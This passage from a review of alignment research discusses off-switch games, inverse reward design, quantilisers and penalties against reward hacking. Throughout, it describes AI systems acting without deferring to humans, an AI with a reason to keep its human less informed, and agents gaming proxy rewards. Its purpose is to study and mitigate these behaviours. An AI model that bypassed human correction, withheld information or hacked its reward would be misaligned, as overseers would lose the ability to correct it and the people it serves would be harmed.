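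An AI with a sensible prior might be right to ignore a doubtful answer. The off-switch game was supposed to protect people from an AI whose designers had got its goals wrong, but Neth worries that it depends on those designers getting the prior right, which is presumably just as hard. He borrows another example from Russell, in which an AI has a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough that people would accept this, and expects some noise in their answers, it goes ahead without asking.

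The formula above implies that that AI would ask people about an orange sky if its prior gave enough weight to the possibility that they would hate it. So an AI can ignore what people say about hotels and still be correctable in the cases that matter most, but only if it knows which cases those are.

Neth therefore thinks that anyone who wants to prove that an AI will be beneficial faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions about how the AI reasons lead to strong guarantees, but these may not apply to real systems. Weaker assumptions apply to more systems, but little can be proved from them. He leaves open whether researchers can find assumptions in between.

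### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that an AI may act without asking even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI writes code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

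| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses and the payoff is 0. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff over both versions is 1.

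They can do better if the AI runs the code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for version 2.0. Running the version 1.0 code is worth 1 on average, since at worst it fails harmlessly. When the AI asks, she knows the code is for version 2.0, so she agrees only if her computer runs that version. Asking is therefore worth 2.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75, and no other pair of policies does better.

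Here the AI skips some questions so that when it does ask, the question tells her something about the code it has written. If it could tell her which code it had written, it could leave every decision to her and their average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always defers if it can tell the human everything it has observed, or if the human already knows everything relevant that the AI knows.

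Between these extremes, a little more information or communication can have the opposite effect. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which the AI defers less often after the human learns more or after the AI gains a limited way to send her messages. Either change makes new combinations of decisions possible, and the best of these may involve fewer questions. If the human ignores what the AI reveals by asking a question, giving her more information can make both of them worse off. The AI then has a reason to keep her less informed, much like the assistants that interfere with what people observe.

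The policies in these examples give the human the highest possible expected reward by definition, but Garber and colleagues still see a risk, because the reward function may not capture everything she cares about. If the AI skips the question because asking looks inefficient, she loses a chance to notice that something is missing. They don't know how often such cases occur in practice. They also assume that asking takes no effort and that the AI and the human interact only once.

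### Learning from people who can't rank their options

Most versions of the game start with the AI's belief about the human's values already in place. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the AI learns. The human first sends the AI a list of choices she has made between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The AI infers her values from these choices and then compares a new option with the one she already has. It can carry out the new option, do nothing or defer to her.

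Benavoli and colleagues call her boundedly rational if random noise affects her choices, and they prove the following:

| | AI is certain of her values | AI is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She is rational | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is best |
| She is boundedly rational | Deferring is never best | It depends on how uncertain the AI is and how noisy she is |

If answering the AI takes her some effort, an AI that is certain of her values never defers, even if she is rational.

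Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which an AI learned about a person's values from 30 noisy choices. An AI that kept only its best estimate of those values never deferred to her. Three others, which represented their uncertainty in different ways, deferred in some cases and made similar decisions to one another. They conclude that designers shouldn't use a model, such as an ordinary neural network, that gives only a best guess about human values.

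The simulations show that some representation of uncertainty is necessary. They don't test whether it is enough when the AI's assumptions are wrong, because the AI knew the prior the simulated values were drawn from and how noisy the choices were. Benavoli and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to know the prior in a real application.

It is also unclear how to give this kind of uncertainty to the systems that companies actually build. Astral Codex Ten points out that developers train modern AI by rewarding good results, and that this process has no obvious place for a probability distribution over human values. Russell answers that the difficulty applies only to deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with methods people can programme more directly.

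People can give inconsistent answers because they can't compare the options, as well as because of noise. The commuter who can't rank her office job against a teaching job may lean towards one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. In a follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare looks boundedly rational to the AI. The AI interprets her reversals as mistakes, which weakens its reason to defer to her. Developers of language models create this problem whenever they make raters pick the better of two answers without letting them say that neither is better.

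The remedy is for the AI to represent the human's values with a set of reward functions, as economists do for incomplete preferences. In this version, an uncertain AI never has a better option than deferring to a rational human. But if the reward functions rank the options differently, the theory doesn't determine what the AI should do. Benavoli and colleagues expect such an AI to defer more often, because several reward functions are harder to estimate than one.

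Benavoli and colleagues propose a shutdown rule that doesn't rely on uncertainty. If the human tells the AI to shut down, obeying takes priority over any amount of success at its task, just as every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B in a dictionary. The AI would obey no matter how sure it was that the human was making a mistake. The rule is easy to state, but they warn that it would be hard for an AI to learn from examples of what people prefer.

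## Can cautious optimisation limit the damage?

An AI that obeys a shutdown order is safe only if somebody notices the problem in time. A designer can add protection by accepting that the inferred reward is wrong in places and changing how the AI optimises it. Karwowski and colleagues, for example, propose early stopping, using the angle between two rewards to decide when to stop optimising. A designer can also make the AI plan for the worst plausible reward, choose from the better part of ordinary behaviour, or incur a penalty for leaving familiar situations. All of these methods make the AI less useful, and they work only if the designer is right about where the reward is likely to be wrong.

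### Planning for situations the reward never covered

People who write a reward function check that it works in the situations they have in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an AI should treat even a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in the light of those situations. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive through the lava.

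The AI works backwards from the written reward with Bayes' theorem. The likelihood is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w*·φ(ξ)]),

where w* is the true weight on each feature of the terrain, w̃ is what Alice wrote and M̃ is the training environment. The path ξ is one that a robot following w̃ would take in that environment, and φ(ξ) measures how much of each feature it contains. The formula is a Boltzmann model of a person who chooses a reward function instead of an action, and β measures how good she is at it. As an approximation, the robot can work out how the written reward would make it behave in training, pretend that it has seen β demonstrations of that behaviour, and run IRL on them.

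The training environment contains no lava, so every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there. Alice's reward function therefore provides no evidence about that weight, and the robot's belief about it does not change from its prior. This is partial identifiability again, but here the robot can use it to identify which parts of the reward not to trust.

A robot that optimised the average of the candidate rewards would ignore this uncertainty. Suppose each step costs 1 point, the direct path takes 4 steps, 2 of them on lava, and the way round takes 8. A step on lava could also add −10, 0 or 10 points, with equal probability. Lava adds nothing on average, so the direct path scores −4 and the way round −8, and the robot drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidate reward functions and choose the path with the best worst-case score.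 The direct path could score −24, while the way round still scores −8, so the robot goes round.

They tested this on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. In one version, two sensors agreed about every square in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. In the more realistic versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw readings per square. The cautious robot still avoided lava much better than one that took the reward literally. The task was harder for both when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model describes how real designers make mistakes.

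The method has no general guarantee. It works only if the prior includes something close to the true reward. It also makes the robot avoid good things it hasn't met before, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Hadfield-Menell's thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), uses the same kind of inference to support designs in which people keep updating the proxy.

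Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, which can determine the option the AI picks. The three readings of the commuter's journeys are that she cares only about minutes, that she dislikes changing trains, and that she also wants to live near her sister. Compared with the direct train, the faster service is 6 minutes worse in the worst case and the flat beside the office is 150 minutes worse, so a cautious AI keeps her on the direct train. But if the AI compares everything with the faster service, the direct train is 4 minutes worse under two of the readings, so the AI books the faster service. The reference option has an advantage because its value is zero under every reading. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's starting position as the reference, which makes the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain.

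To optimise cautiously, an AI that infers values from behaviour would have to keep track of which situations the behaviour covered. The commuter's choice of trains doesn't show how much she values clean water, so a cautious AI would treat the value of clean water as unknown and leave her water supply alone. It can do this only if it can represent water.

### Picking from the better part of ordinary behaviour

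Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that doesn't require a list of candidate rewards, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The designer supplies a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The AI ranks these actions by its own estimate of their value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Taylor called such an AI a quantiliser. At q = 1 it imitates people, and as q shrinks it approaches full optimisation over the actions people might take.

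The guarantee follows in two steps. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in ordinary behaviour and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If c(a) is the harm that action a does and the AI has failed to notice, and it is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

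The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, whatever the AI's reward function. MIRI adds that no other strategy with this limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

Suppose the AI is again looking for a flat, and true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 10. Of the flats that people like the commuter ordinarily rent, 1 in 10,000 has a dangerous gas heater, which does 10,000 units of harm. The inferred reward doesn't cover heaters, and by bad luck it ranks exactly these flats highest. A full optimiser is certain to pick one of them. The table shows what happens with a quantiliser.

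| Fraction q | Average true value of the safe flats it picks from | Expected harm from heaters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 9.0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 12.4 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 18.8 | 100 |

The best q here is about 0.25, where she gains about 5 overall. At q = 0.01 the AI finds much better flats but exposes her to harm that far outweighs the benefit. To choose q well, the designer needs to know roughly how much unnoticed harm people ordinarily do.

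The guarantee also assumes that the inferred reward overlooks only harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens if it also overlooks benefits. Let U be the inferred reward and I everything it leaves out. If I averages at least −k in ordinary behaviour and never exceeds c, then

E_Q[U + I] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

The last term appears because overlooked benefits can hide overlooked harm. Suppose half of all ordinary flats have kind neighbours, worth 100, and the other half have awful ones, worth −100. The average is zero, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless. But if the inferred reward ranks the flats with awful neighbours higher, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 picks only from those and loses 100. Carey proves that if there is no limit on either overlooked benefits or overlooked harm, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

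He also tested quantilisers on three computer games, using recordings of human players and rewards that a machine could easily exploit. In one game, the AI had to make a one-legged figure hop forward, but its reward measured only how far the figure leaned. An AI that fully optimised this reward leaned over and fell. In all three games, the quantilisers achieved more of the true reward than the full optimisers did. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. In theory, the best result should have come from a pinball game, the only one where the guarantee applied. Carey points out that the quantilisers had only a sample of human behaviour and learned to copy it imperfectly. A small q makes this worse, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is fewer than four.

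Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. Suppose people skip a safety check on one day in ten, and an accident happens only if the check is skipped three days running. Normally the chance of this is 1 in 1,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that decides separately each day, and whose reward favours skipping the check, skips it every day. This makes the accident 1,000 times as likely, although each decision stays within the limit of making an action at most 10 times as likely. The AI can avoid this by ranking whole three-day plans instead of single actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalises quantilisation to repeated decisions by assuming that costs are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm.

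Quantilisation suits IRL because it needs records of ordinary behaviour, which an AI that learns values by watching people already has. A quantilising AI in an office would not turn the paperclips into staples, because nobody there has ever done so. For the same reason, it would never use a new power for anything good. *When to use quantilization* also doubts that the guarantee fits an AI with a fully general task, because even ordinary actions can have enormous effects when an AI chooses them more often.

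### Penalties for leaving familiar situations

Developers of language models set a softer limit by penalising a model for moving away from a reference policy, but Fluri and colleagues proved that such penalties can fail. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan looked for a penalty with a guarantee.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy, such as typical human driving. This is less strict than an earlier definition of a proxy that is safe to optimise, which accepted only multiples of the true reward and so excluded almost every proxy that people use. Reward hacking then means that an AI optimises a reasonable proxy and achieves less true reward than the base policy does.

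In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But an AI that optimises average speed makes its cars block the slip road onto the motorway, so traffic on the motorway moves fast while everybody on the slip road waits indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block the slip road, so this problem couldn't be seen from the correlation in ordinary traffic.

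Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any policy π that does nothing the base policy b never does,

[J(π, R) − J(b, R)]/σ_R ≥ (1/r) { [J(π, R̃) − J(b, R̃)]/σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) }.

J is the expected return, R is the true reward, R̃ is the proxy, and the two σ's are the standard deviations of R and R̃ under the base policy b. χ² is the average, under π, of the ratio of how often π visits each state and action to how often b does, minus 1. The square root is the most that the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward can add to the proxy gain of a policy this far from b, so any gain beyond it must reflect an increase in true reward.

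The bound applies to a quantiliser that makes a single choice, for which χ² is 1/q − 1. If the proxy is normally distributed, the results in standard deviations are as follows.

| Actions the AI picks from | Gain in the proxy | Guaranteed true gain if r = 0.8 | Guaranteed true gain if r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | −0.06 | 0.86 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | −4.1 | −0.46 |

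A better proxy allows harder optimisation, but even a correlation of 0.95 guarantees nothing for the top 1%.

Laidlaw and colleagues let the AI maximise the proxy minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃ √(1 − r²), instead of fixing a fraction in advance. If no policy scores higher than the base policy on this objective, the AI can keep to the base policy. The method is therefore guaranteed to prevent reward hacking, but not to improve on the base policy.

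The usual penalty for language models compares how likely each action is in a given state, while this one compares which states the AI ends up in. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An AI that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy by the usual measure, even as the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states detects the drift. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a limit on the loss of true reward. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, but they differ for an AI that uses tools or holds a long conversation.

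The usual KL penalty also grows too slowly. When an AI switches from an answer the base policy gives once in a thousand times to one it gives once in a million, the KL penalty only doubles, whereas √χ² grows about 32-fold. The proxy's error on the rarer answer could be larger by the same factor as √χ² without increasing the variance of the error.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. The table shows the median true reward, and higher is better.

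| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Usual KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visited states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
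| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The new penalty prevented reward hacking in every test, but it preserved much more usefulness in some than in others. In the traffic and diabetes simulations, the AI achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%.

These figures are for the best of the penalty strengths the researchers tried. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way, and the formula for λ requires r. In the chatbot test, the researchers used a larger reward model in place of people's real preferences. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and uses robust optimisation, which plans for the worst case within a set of possibilities.

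It is hard to know r when the reward is inferred from behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong's negated reading of the commuter has an r of −1. The definition excludes this reading, but her behaviour is consistent with it, so the designer needs a normative assumption to fix the sign of r before the penalty can help.

### When the reward is occasionally very wrong

How well a penalty works also depends on how common extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they become rarer more slowly, as in financial returns.

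Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. This policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally does something with an enormous proxy reward. Suppose it gives answers with a proxy reward above t in a fraction 10/t of cases, which raises the average by about 10 or more. The table compares a heavy tail, where the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base policy, with a light tail, where that probability is exp(−t).

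| Threshold t | How often the AI exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail | √χ², heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 10,000 |

If the errors are heavy-tailed, the AI can make the KL penalty almost disappear by exploiting rarer and larger ones, which it can't do if they are light-tailed. When the errors are heavy-tailed but the true value is light-tailed, the true value ends up no higher than under the base policy, because the AI hardly ever acts differently from that policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the theorem shows only that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it makes things worse.

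Applying the KL penalty to visited states instead of actions doesn't solve this problem. The χ² penalty seems to solve it, but only if the proxy has a finite variance, which Laidlaw and colleagues also need to define r. In that case, the penalty rises as the AI exploits rarer errors, as the last column shows. If the tail shrinks like 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite and the χ² penalty vanishes too.

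Quantilisers have a related weakness. Kwa and colleagues consider an AI that accepts only options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold. They show that if the proxy's error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value of the accepted options back to the average of all options, because their high proxy values come from error. Under these conditions, a quantiliser with a very small q would take on more risk for no benefit.

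If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. But independence is a strong condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors average zero at every level of true value but are large for mediocre options and absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre options, and the gain from optimisation disappears.

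They examined two open reward models for language to find out which case applies in practice. The scores of 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for unusually high-scoring strings of text. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

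Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall under optimisation, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably do depend on the true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. None of these experiments measured the tails of a reward that an algorithm inferred by watching people act.

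### When the best estimate is good enough

Caution isn't always an improvement. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong describes a robot that can stand on a left, middle or right square. It assigns a 50.1% probability to only time on the left square being valuable, and 49.9% to only time on the right square being valuable. The best policy is to go left and stay there for ever, even though this looks like a typical Goodhart failure, because a tiny difference in probability makes the robot ignore the right square completely.

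Armstrong argues that the policy is correct. Suppose somebody cares only about the right-hand square and doesn't know in advance which candidate the robot will find more likely. If the robot commits to the candidate it finds more likely, it has an even chance of spending all its time on that square. If it moves back and forth as a compromise, it spends half its time in the middle and only one turn in four on the right-hand square, so this person should prefer a robot that commits.

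People fear Goodhart's law, in Armstrong's view, because they know that human values aren't like this. He thinks nobody should be unduly worried about optimising an estimate if four conditions hold:

- The AI optimises a Bayesian average of the candidate rewards, not only the most likely one.
- The true reward is among the candidates, and the prior doesn't penalise it.
- The candidates are on a comparable scale. Otherwise the AI works for whichever one offers huge scores cheaply, as when it manipulates the commuter into wanting something easy to provide.
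- If the true reward has diminishing returns, the AI's candidates include them. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the robot keeps returning to both squares.

If some of these conditions fail, the damage depends on how far the candidates conflict. Suppose one extra square is worth 0.7 under the candidate that favours the left and 0.5 under the other. The robot goes there because the average of about 0.6 is higher than the 0.501 it expects from the left square, and the result has positive value under both candidates. If another square is worth 1.5 under the more likely candidate and −0.1 under the other, the robot goes there even though the result is harmful under the less likely candidate.

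The argument also assumes that the AI can't learn more about the true reward. *Flo's summary for the Alignment Newsletter*, a comment on the essay, objects that an AI which can still gather information should almost never settle for a fixed estimate. Armstrong agreed. Another commenter pointed out that how quickly returns diminish may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate would cause a milder version of the same problem.

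Armstrong thinks the condition on the prior is the hardest to meet. Human values are complicated, so a learning process that favours simple rewards will tend to penalise the true one. If he and Mindermann are right that the correct description of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones, this is a serious problem for IRL. An AI with such a prior could optimise its Bayesian average perfectly and still give almost no weight to what the person wants.
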